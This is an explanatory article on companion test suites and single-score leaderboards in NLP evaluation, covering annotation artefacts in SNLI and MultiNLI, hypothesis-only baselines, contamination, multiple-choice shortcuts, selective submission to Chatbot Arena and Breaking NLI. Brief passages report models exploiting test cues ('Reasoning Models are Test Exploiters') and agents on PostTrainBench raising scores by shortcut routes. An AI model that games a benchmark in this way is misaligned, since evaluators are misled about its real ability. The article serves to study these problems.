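# Companion test suites as a remedy for single-score leaderboards in AI evaluation

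## What benchmarks, leaderboards and companion tests are

A companion test suite is a group of small, targeted test sets whose results AI developers report alongside a model's main benchmark score. Each test set isolates one thing that the main score combines with everything else, such as how the model handles negation, how many training examples it needs, or whether its answers change with the gender of the person in the sentence. The idea developed in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in response to the practice of ranking models by a single accuracy figure. A model could score high on that measure without doing the task as its designers intended.

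A task is a problem specified precisely enough to test, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. A benchmark is a test dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models on a task. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add the condition that a research community has adopted the dataset and rule as its shared way of comparing methods. They trace this practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Researchers in those fields, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, began using a format with public training data, a set of competitors and a referee who scored everyone's predictions the same way. The format appealed partly because a team could test an idea every hour, whereas results had previously come out about twice a year.

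A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. The headline score is the single number that determines the order, and the main test set is the data used to compute it.

Benchmark builders usually collect one large pool of examples and divide it at random into a training part and a test part. This identically distributed split catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because the test examples are new to the model, but it catches little else. Linzen (2020) pointed out in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that any correlation in the training part will hold approximately in the test part too, because both come from the same pool.

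### Natural language inference

Most of the early evidence on companion tests concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (usually labeled "neutral").

Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies and there may or may not be a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

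These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the corpus, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times more than earlier collections of its type. The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a set of about 160,000 descriptions of photographs. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. Because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit one of these categories, it already had a label.

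Photo captions also made contradictions easier to judge. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, which the reader can usually assume when both describe a single photo. To check the labels, four more workers judged about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. At least three of the five people chose the same label for 98% of these pairs, and that label became the final one. All five agreed on 58%.

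The captions also made SNLI narrow. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) observed that descriptions of visible scenes seldom involve time, belief or possibility, and that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. For the hypotheses, 387 crowdworkers followed much the same instructions as those used for SNLI.

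Only five of the ten genres appear in MultiNLI's training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five genres and the "mismatched" set draws on the other five, so researchers can measure how well a model handles kinds of text it wasn't trained on. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. The change of genre barely affected its accuracy, possibly because the premises changed while the people writing the hypotheses, and their instructions, stayed largely the same.

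### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets, including MultiNLI, into a single benchmark. Its tasks cover grammatical acceptability, the sentiment of film reviews, paraphrase and several forms of inference. Developers upload their model's answers to the GLUE website, which scores each task and takes the unweighted mean of the nine results. If a task has two metrics, the site averages those first. A pronoun-resolution task with 146 test items therefore counts as much as a paraphrase task with 391,000.

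Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) followed with *SuperGLUE*, which has eight harder tasks and the same kind of average. They weighted the tasks equally because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently.

Models passed the human baselines quickly. The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch in 2018 to 88.4 in early July 2019, above the human score of 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman (2019) had measured in *Human vs. Muppet*. Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed SuperGLUE's 2019 human baseline of 89.8 at the end of December 2020 with a score of 89.9, according to the *DeBERTa* paper (2020).

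The human figures are only rough estimates, though. Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and twenty examples, and they called their estimate conservative. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that on almost every SuperGLUE task, people had answered only a small subset of the test questions, about 3% in the worst case, while the models answered all of them.

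A model can also beat the human average on a benchmark while people still score higher on most of its tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that DeBERTa's lead did not mean AI had surpassed people on every SuperGLUE task, and the task-by-task scores in the DeBERTa paper confirm this. People scored higher than the DeBERTa model with the 89.9 average on five of the eight tasks, including one that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (80.0 against 76.4). The model led overall by a tenth of a point, but people would lead if the average excluded MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task on which the model was about nine points better when its two metrics are averaged.

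### Shortcuts, artefacts and performance gaps

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the main test set but is not a valid way to do the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to use only the shapes' positions. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training pictures would have the same layout, so it would not reveal this problem.

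An annotation artefact is an accidental pattern, left in a dataset by the way it was made, that a shortcut can exploit. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that in SNLI the words "animal" and "outdoors" are strongly associated with entailment. Both words appear in the sample answer that every worker saw in the instructions, which probably taught workers to replace a specific thing with a general one. Each resulting pair is correct, since a dog in a field is an animal outdoors. Relabelling the pairs one by one could not have revealed the skew, because it is a property of the whole collection.

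A companion test set is a smaller, targeted test set whose results are reported with those of the main one. Gururangan and colleagues released one for SNLI. They trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis without seeing the premise, and kept the test items that it got wrong. They called these items the "Hard" set and encouraged other researchers to use it in addition to the original test.

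The performance gap is a model's score on the main test set minus its score on a companion test set. ESIM scored 85.8% on SNLI's full test set and 71.3% on the Hard set, a gap of 14.5 points.

### From fine-tuned models to general ones

Developers trained the models on the early GLUE leaderboard in two stages. They first trained a network on a large body of ordinary text, typically by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of one task, usually from the benchmark's own training set. For MultiNLI, they fine-tuned the model on about 393,000 sentence pairs, with all their quirks, before testing it.

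Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 by putting the task in the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only an instruction. One-shot testing adds one worked example, and few-shot testing adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. In the same month, Linzen argued on other grounds that nobody should fine-tune a model on the benchmark used to evaluate it. Prompting has since become the normal way to evaluate general language models, and older datasets are now used this way too. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, reuses SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate large language models.

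A model that never trains on SNLI's training pairs cannot learn from them that "outdoors" goes with entailment, which removes the most direct way to pick up that shortcut. Brown and colleagues listed avoiding accidental correlations as one advantage of zero-shot testing, except for correlations that are widespread in the pretraining text.

That exception matters, because the text of the first stage comes largely from the web, and so do benchmarks. *Task Contamination* (2023) describes a simple probe in which researchers ask a model to produce training examples for a benchmark task. GPT-3 series models from davinci-001 onwards could do this for every tested dataset that was older than their training data, so their "zero-shot" scores on those tasks may not be zero-shot. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a stricter standard than a search for leaked test items, and counts a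 model as contaminated if it has seen data from the same distribution as the test. This is the right standard for shortcuts, because a model that has read a benchmark's training set on the web is at least partly in the position of a fine-tuned model, even if every test item is new to it. Some of this exposure is deliberate, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats intentionally including benchmark data in training as the most direct form of gaming.

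Accidental patterns can also enter through the prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task about whether a bet was worth taking. In all the worked examples in the prompt, bets with a good expected value had won and bad ones had lost, which does not always happen with real bets. Small models answered the test questions roughly at random, while larger ones picked up this pattern, judged bets by their outcome and were consistently wrong.

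Test items also contain clues to the answer, which no change in training removes. Many current benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the wrong options often differ from the right one in ways unrelated to the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can score using only such differences. They fine-tuned a small language model to choose among the options without seeing the question. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions with four options each, it reached 39%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41%, where chance is 10%. Without fine-tuning, the same model still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so for this model and benchmark, a little under half of the advantage over chance remained.

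It is less clear whether models lean on such clues when they can also read the question, and Chandak and colleagues note that they need not. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, gives some reason to think that they do. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their own results on the same questions in free-text form. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. It found simple shortcuts in some cases and less objectionable strategies in others, so a right answer without the question is not always a sign of cheating.

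### The question

Several critics of leaderboards have called for more than a single score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argued that the pursuit of accuracy had come at the expense of fairness, efficiency and robustness. They wanted leaderboards to require developers to report other statistics that matter in practice, so that users could re-rank the models by their own priorities. Linzen also wanted breakdowns, but noted with some discouragement that GLUE already published scores for each task, along with expert-written diagnostic examples, and that these had never attracted as much attention as the headline score.

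The two questions are whether reporting several targeted tests beside the headline score exposes shortcuts and whether it discourages them. A suite could expose shortcuts but leave developers no reason to change anything if the ranking is still based on the headline score alone.

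## How a single score rewards shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can top a leaderboard without anyone intending it. The shortcut starts as a habit among the people writing the data. Linzen describes crowdworkers who, when asked to contradict "the man is sleeping," simply insert "not." They seldom need "not" to write an entailment, so in the finished dataset the word usually goes with the label "contradiction." When the benchmark's builders split the dataset at random, this artefact ends up in both the training and test sets.

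During training, the model picks up the pattern because it helps predict the labels. It tends to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not." This is a bad rule, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping," but it works often enough on the test set to raise the model's score and therefore its rank on the leaderboard.

A higher rank brings rewards. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), language researcher Benjamin Heinzerling wrote that a record score on a common dataset practically guaranteed a paper's acceptance at a conference. His impression was that reviewers often rejected papers that only introduced a new dataset. Companies also have a commercial interest in high scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 critiques of benchmarks and found misaligned incentives and gaming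 among the recurring complaints. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

A single-score ranking can go wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and some cue points to the right label in 900 of them. Model A follows the cue, while Model B ignores it and does the task with the same accuracy on every kind of item.

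| | Items where the cue is right (900) | Items where the cue is wrong (100) | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 855 correct (95%) | 10 correct (10%) | 86.5% |
| Model B | 774 correct (86%) | 86 correct (86%) | 86.0% |

Model A ranks first by half a point. On the 100 items where the cue is wrong, it scores 10% and Model B scores 86%, but the leaderboard doesn't show this. If those 100 items formed a companion test set, the performance gap between the full test and the companion set would be 76.5 points for Model A and zero for Model B.

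Which model ranks first depends on how common the cue is. If the cue is right in a share *p* of the items, Model A scores 10 + 85*p* percent, which beats Model B's 86% only when *p* is above about 0.894. With 890 such items instead of 900, Model A would come second. With 500, it would score 52.5%. A model that relies only on a shortcut therefore needs it to work nearly all the time to beat a competent model. Most real models combine both approaches, though, and one that can partly do the task may still gain points by following the cue when its confidence is low.

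### Right answers from part of the input

Researchers can check a benchmark for cues by hiding information the task requires and measuring how well a classifier still does. In natural language inference, they hide the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has nothing to infer from, so it should do little better than always giving the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues picked out SNLI's Hard set with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, it got 53.9% right on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

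The words the classifier could exploit reflect the easiest ways to write each kind of sentence. Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "never." They also often contain "sleeping," which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat," probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses add a plausible detail that the caption doesn't settle, such as "tall," "sad" or a reason for what someone is doing. This makes them longer, and about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. No single word is very frequent, so the classifier gets its accuracy from many small cues.

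DIIN, the best of the three leading models that Gururangan and colleagues tested, scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that fastText got right and 72.7% on the Hard set. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap is consistent with their conclusion, although items without helpful cues may also be harder in other ways. DIIN was still far from a Model A, because fastText scores zero on the Hard set by construction, and a model that only followed the same cues would have done very badly there.

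In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. The network beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The relative gains were largest on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and on MultiNLI, both of which used hypotheses written by people.

Cues also came from automatic conversion. One of the ten datasets was converted automatically from linguistic annotations about the participants in an event, such as whether they were aware of it. The network scored 86.6% on it without the premise, while the best published model, which used both sentences, had scored 80.6%. On four other datasets the network did no better than the baseline, so hypothesis-only cues are common but avoidable. Poliak and colleagues recommended reporting a hypothesis-only result with every new dataset.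 They also acknowledged that some of the network's correct answers might come from knowledge of the world, which would be less of a problem than a quirk of the data.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) went further and removed the cues from a test of argument comprehension. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions linking the reason to the claim. One warrant supports the claim and the other supports its opposite. For the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google," the right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

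Chance is 50% on this task, and only one system in the original competition had scored above 60%. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do this well, so they looked for cues in the warrants. In 64% of the items, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not," and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. When they gave BERT only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

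To balance the cues, the revised test set includes a second version of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so its wording alone cannot reveal the answer. On this set, BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao concluded that cues explained all of BERT's 77%. Part of their argument is weak. The 77% and 71% are the best of 20 runs, and the medians were about 71% and 68%. They also explained the six-point gap between the two figures by adding up gains from separate experiments, which need not combine that way. The balanced test is much stronger evidence. It corresponds to setting *p* to one half in the example above, and BERT scored almost exactly what a model relying on the warrants alone would score. Niven and Kao wanted the balanced version to become the standard test, and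 Heinzerling praised them for telling readers to discard their own record result.

### What the ranking leaves out

Two opinion papers from 2020 moved the criticism from individual datasets to leaderboards in general. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* borrows the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the leaderboard and the practitioner, someone who will use the model, as two consumers of the same models. They acknowledge that a leaderboard is not a real consumer, but treating it as one lets them compare what raises a model's rank with what makes it useful. If the ranking perfectly reflected a practitioner's priorities, the leaderboard and the practitioner would have the same utility function.

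Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe three differences between how leaderboards and practitioners value a model. One is that a gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it moves the model past a competitor, while a practitioner benefits from any gain. Suppose a simple word-counting model scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%. A small, fast model that scores 85% could be what many users need, but its developers would gain little on the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that most models submitted to the SNLI leaderboard were large and scored above 85%.

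The ranking also does not account for a model's size, energy use or response time. The SNLI leaderboard listed each model's size but did not use it in the ranking. A model can therefore rank first and still be useless to someone who cannot afford to run it.

The score also leaves out robustness. Practitioners want a model that copes with unfamiliar data and deliberately misleading inputs, and that works equally well for different groups of people, but these qualities don't affect a model's rank unless the main test set happens to measure them. Models A and B differ most in robustness. A practitioner whose own data lacked the cue would be much better off with Model B, even though Model A ranks higher.

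Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe brittle and biased models as a common side effect of leaderboards measuring so little, and write that leaderboards "do not necessarily incentivize" such models. Developers also respond to other incentives. DistilBERT is a version of BERT that is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Its developers built it even though leaderboards gave no credit for size or speed.

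This defence is correct about the scoring rule. A model that reached 86.5% by doing the task would tie with Model A, so the rule itself doesn't favour the shortcut. Whether the leaderboard encourages shortcuts in practice depends on whether they are an easier way to gain points than doing the task. *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), a blog post by shash42, who co-authored the choices-only experiments described earlier, argues that people and training algorithms tend to find the easiest way, so a benchmark measures whatever most easily raises its score.

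One of the post's examples is PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can automate AI research. Each agent has ten hours and a single processor to improve a small language model. The two leading agents mostly did this by training the small model on reasoning written by stronger models. That works on the benchmark, but it doesn't help a developer improve on the strongest existing model.

Linzen criticizes the whole procedure behind benchmarks like GLUE, calling it pretraining-agnostic, identically distributed evaluation. "Pretraining-agnostic" means that the ranking does not account for how much text a model was trained on before fine-tuning. By Linzen's estimates, BERT trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and Google's T5 on about 130 billion a year later, while a person hears or reads fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE,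 although the two models have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in scale. Because such a ranking reflects the combined effect of design, data and computing power, it cannot show which design learns best.

"Identically distributed" refers to the random split, which Linzen argues favours flexible networks that can learn the fine statistical detail of one dataset, whether or not that detail holds elsewhere. Together, the two features reward developers for scaling up a flexible learner and fitting it closely to the benchmark.

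Even so, Linzen sees value in a shared score, which lets some groups build benchmarks, others propose new models and new ways of getting answers from them, and others with the necessary engineers and computers train the models at full scale. Linzen's complaint is that this division of labour had stopped working. Groups with large computers were raising benchmark scores, while other researchers documented the same models' unreliable behaviour in well-regarded papers that had little effect on how anyone built the next model. Linzen therefore proposed adding a leaderboard for models that generalise well from little data, rather than abolishing rankings.

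Both papers reason from incentives and a handful of examples. Neither measured how developers would behave under a different ranking.

### Cues in newer benchmarks

Language models now write much of the data that crowdworkers used to write, and their data contains artefacts too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. Classifiers given only the hypothesis scored between 86% and 96% on the models' data, compared with 72% on the human version. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The models' artefacts also resembled those in human data, as a classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses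 (88%) than on other human ones (72%).

Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same problem. Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions about images, without seeing the images or the questions. Wrong options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. The classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU with questions and options written by a language model, compared with 39% on the original.

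Repairs have had mixed results. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, switched to two options per question after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked. The fine-tuned classifier still scored 83%, where chance is 50%. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Models that were simply given the options in a prompt did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

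Filtering has a similar weakness. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal exam questions that a model could answer from the options alone. That model could not use this shortcut on the remaining questions, but a stronger model could. Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen another problem. If a dataset's builders delete every contradiction that contains "no," the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a new cue.

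These experiments show that cues exist, but it is harder to show that models use them when they can read the whole question. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple word-count classifiers on 19 benchmarks. The classifiers predicted the answers well on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others. The researchers then tested whether 44 language models did better on the items the classifiers got right than on those they got wrong. Some models did, as they would if they relied on the same cues, but the pattern was uneven and the researchers called the evidence inconclusive.

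*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence against alarm. It examines how models reach the right answer when they see only the options. If the options are polystyrene plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of and infer that the question is about recycling.

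A model that picks the right answer from the options alone may be using a shortcut, or it may have inferred the question. To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues had three strong models answer without seeing the question and then guess what it was. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, this criterion reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

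They also removed the shortcut items from 12 benchmarks and ranked ten language models again. The order did not change, even for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were only 0.4 points apart. Removing badly written questions had a larger effect, moving some models by up to two places. The method uses a language model to judge whether two questions match, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges on 82% of the items. The unchanged ranking still matters for the example of Models A and B, because a cue changes the order only if some models use it more than others. If all ten models benefit about equally, their scores are too high but their ranking stays the same.

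Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed places when they had to write out their answers instead of choosing from options. Requiring written answers changes a test more than removing suspect items does, because it tests whether a model can produce an answer and not only recognise it. For one small model on hard mathematics problems, multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with its written answers. In 85% of the disagreements, it chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself.

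Fine-tuned classifiers, which many organisations still use for narrow tasks, can fail more severely. For *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained one to detect fake news in Urdu. In the training collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones were mostly short news flashes. On a held-out part of the same collection, the model scored 0.929 on F1, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1. Haroon then tested it on a second collection, where both kinds of article averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of these articles fake, although about half were real, so its accuracy was about 50%.

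Haroon attributes the failed transfer to article length, which is plausible but unproven. Cutting every article in the first collection to at most 50 words lowered the score only to 0.922. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words and could still be told apart from the shortened fakes by length. Haroon did not test the model trained on shortened articles on the second collection, which would have been a better check. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer as the average over the two classes, but that figure fits the "real" class alone, and the average would be about 0.34.

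The same study includes a clearer case, an English collection in which all the real news comes from Reuters and all the fake news from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Simple word-count classifiers scored a perfect 1.000 on it, and a model could do the same by recognising Reuters' style. A model trained on this collection performed at chance on articles from a wider range of sources.

### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

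Developers who can choose which results to publish can also gain rank without building a better model or exploiting a cue in the test items. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates each model's strength β from all the votes, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

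Singh and colleagues found that the site allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, ten from Google between January and March of that year, and none from university laboratories.

This inflates scores because every estimate contains some luck. A developer who publishes the highest of *N* estimates will on average publish one that is too high, even if the *N* models are identical:

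E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a developer who could hide the lower score would still gain four places. If 27 identical models had the same margin of error, the best of them would score about 20 points too high on average.

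Real versions differ from each other, which increases the possible gain. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but their paper is inconsistent about the results. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models to visitors less often than competing models.

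Private testing also gives a company more of the site's prompts, which it can use for training. To estimate how much this training helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

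## Tests of word meaning and word choice

A classifier can label two thirds of SNLI correctly without the premise, so a high SNLI score is weak evidence that a model has learned what the words mean. Older inference systems looked up word relations in hand-built resources such as WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms, opposites and broader categories. The neural networks that did well on SNLI learned from text alone, and when researchers added WordNet to one of them, its score barely rose. Either the networks had already learned these relations or SNLI hardly tested them.

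*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduced a companion test set to check whether natural language inference (NLI) systems can draw simple inferences from word meaning. Researchers usually call the test set Breaking NLI.

### How Breaking NLI works

Each premise comes from SNLI's training set, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with one word replaced. To get entailments, Glockner and colleagues swapped in a synonym or a broader term, so "A little girl is very sad" became "A little girl is very unhappy." To get contradictions, they used an opposite or a mutually exclusive member of the same category, such as a different country or colour, so "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar." A few neutral pairs arose unintentionally, as when "wine" became "champagne."

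The replacement words came mostly from websites for people learning English, and all of them occurred in SNLI's training data. The number of training examples containing each word ranged from 1 for "Portugal" to 248,051 for "man", with a median of about 150. When a model fails on these pairs, the cause therefore can't be a word missing from its training data, and the rest of the sentence also appeared there.

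Automatic replacement sometimes produces nonsense, for example when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. The researchers discarded any sentence in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. If any worker found the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical, the researchers removed the pair. If most workers said the events differed, the label was contradiction. Otherwise it was neutral if the hypothesis added information and entailment if it didn't.

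This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI by the same method, so people find the new pairs easier. Some labels depend on a convention. A man could hold a saxophone and a guitar at once, but the pair counts as a contradiction because SNLI's guidelines assume that a caption mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene.

The models, all trained on SNLI, did much worse than people:

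| System | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |
| WordNet baseline | – | 85.8% | – |

Decomposable Attention matches words in the premise with similar words in the hypothesis and compares each pair. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder summarises each sentence separately before comparing the two. KIM works like ESIM, but when it compares two words it also receives a code for how WordNet relates them. KIM and ESIM score less than a point apart on SNLI, so adding WordNet would seem to make almost no difference if that were the only test. On Breaking NLI, they are 17.9 points apart.

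The WordNet baseline uses only the original word and its replacement, without a neural network. It predicts "entailment" if the two are synonyms or the new word is broader, "neutral" if the new word is narrower, and "contradiction" if they are opposites or closely related members of the same category. If WordNet lists no relation, the answer counts as wrong. This simple rule scores 85.8%, which confirms that the test requires little besides word knowledge, as its builders intended.

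A network with access to WordNet did not always use it. On the 60 pairs that swap one planet for another, the baseline got every answer right, while KIM got 5.0% right and ESIM 3.3%.

### What the networks had learned

ESIM scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, but 25.4% on countries and 21.0% on ordinal numbers such as "fifth." To see why, Glockner and colleagues counted, for each pair of words, the training contradictions that had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis.

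| Training contradictions containing the word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

Both words were in ESIM's vocabulary in every case, but it mostly identified them as mutually exclusive only if its training data included examples in which that pair produced a contradiction. A person who knows that Mexico and Peru are countries doesn't need such an example. The number of possible pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of words, so no training set will cover them all. Glockner and colleagues called learning word meanings this way very inefficient.

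The table shows only a correlation. Frequent pairs may be easier for other reasons, and the researchers did not add examples of the rare pairs and retrain ESIM. Training the models on SNLI and MultiNLI together raised ESIM's score on the new test from 65.6% to 74.9% and Decomposable Attention's from 51.9% to 65.8%. Adding SciTail, a collection of about 27,000 pairs made from science exam questions, raised ESIM's score by two points and slightly lowered the scores of the other two networks.

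The way these networks represent words is another part of the explanation. Each word starts as a list of numbers, called an embedding, computed from the contexts in which the word appears. "Japan" and "China" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are similar, much like those of two synonyms. Decomposable Attention, which does not adjust its embeddings during training, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the two words had moderately similar embeddings and 20.2% when the embeddings were nearly identical.

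### The skew towards contradiction

Breaking NLI has its own artefact. Of its 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than every system in the original study, including the two that used WordNet.

Glockner and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the skew made the set unsuitable for training or as a main evaluation set, and suggested using it in addition to SNLI's own test. Using both makes it easy to spot a model that always answers "contradiction", because SNLI's labels are balanced and the model would get only about a third of its items right.

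A model that exploited the skew would have scored higher than ESIM did, so the skew doesn't explain the low scores, and ESIM's mistakes on contradictions are real. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model could earn one by knowing what the words mean or by favoring the answer "contradiction."

The published results by category allow a rough correction. Nearly all the entailments are in the synonyms category, which has 894 pairs. The table below gives each system's accuracy on those pairs, its accuracy on all the others, and the average of the two.

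| System | Synonym pairs | All other pairs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 97.5% | 46.3% | 71.9% |
| ESIM | 99.7% | 61.4% | 80.6% |
| KIM | 92.1% | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| WordNet baseline | 70.5% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
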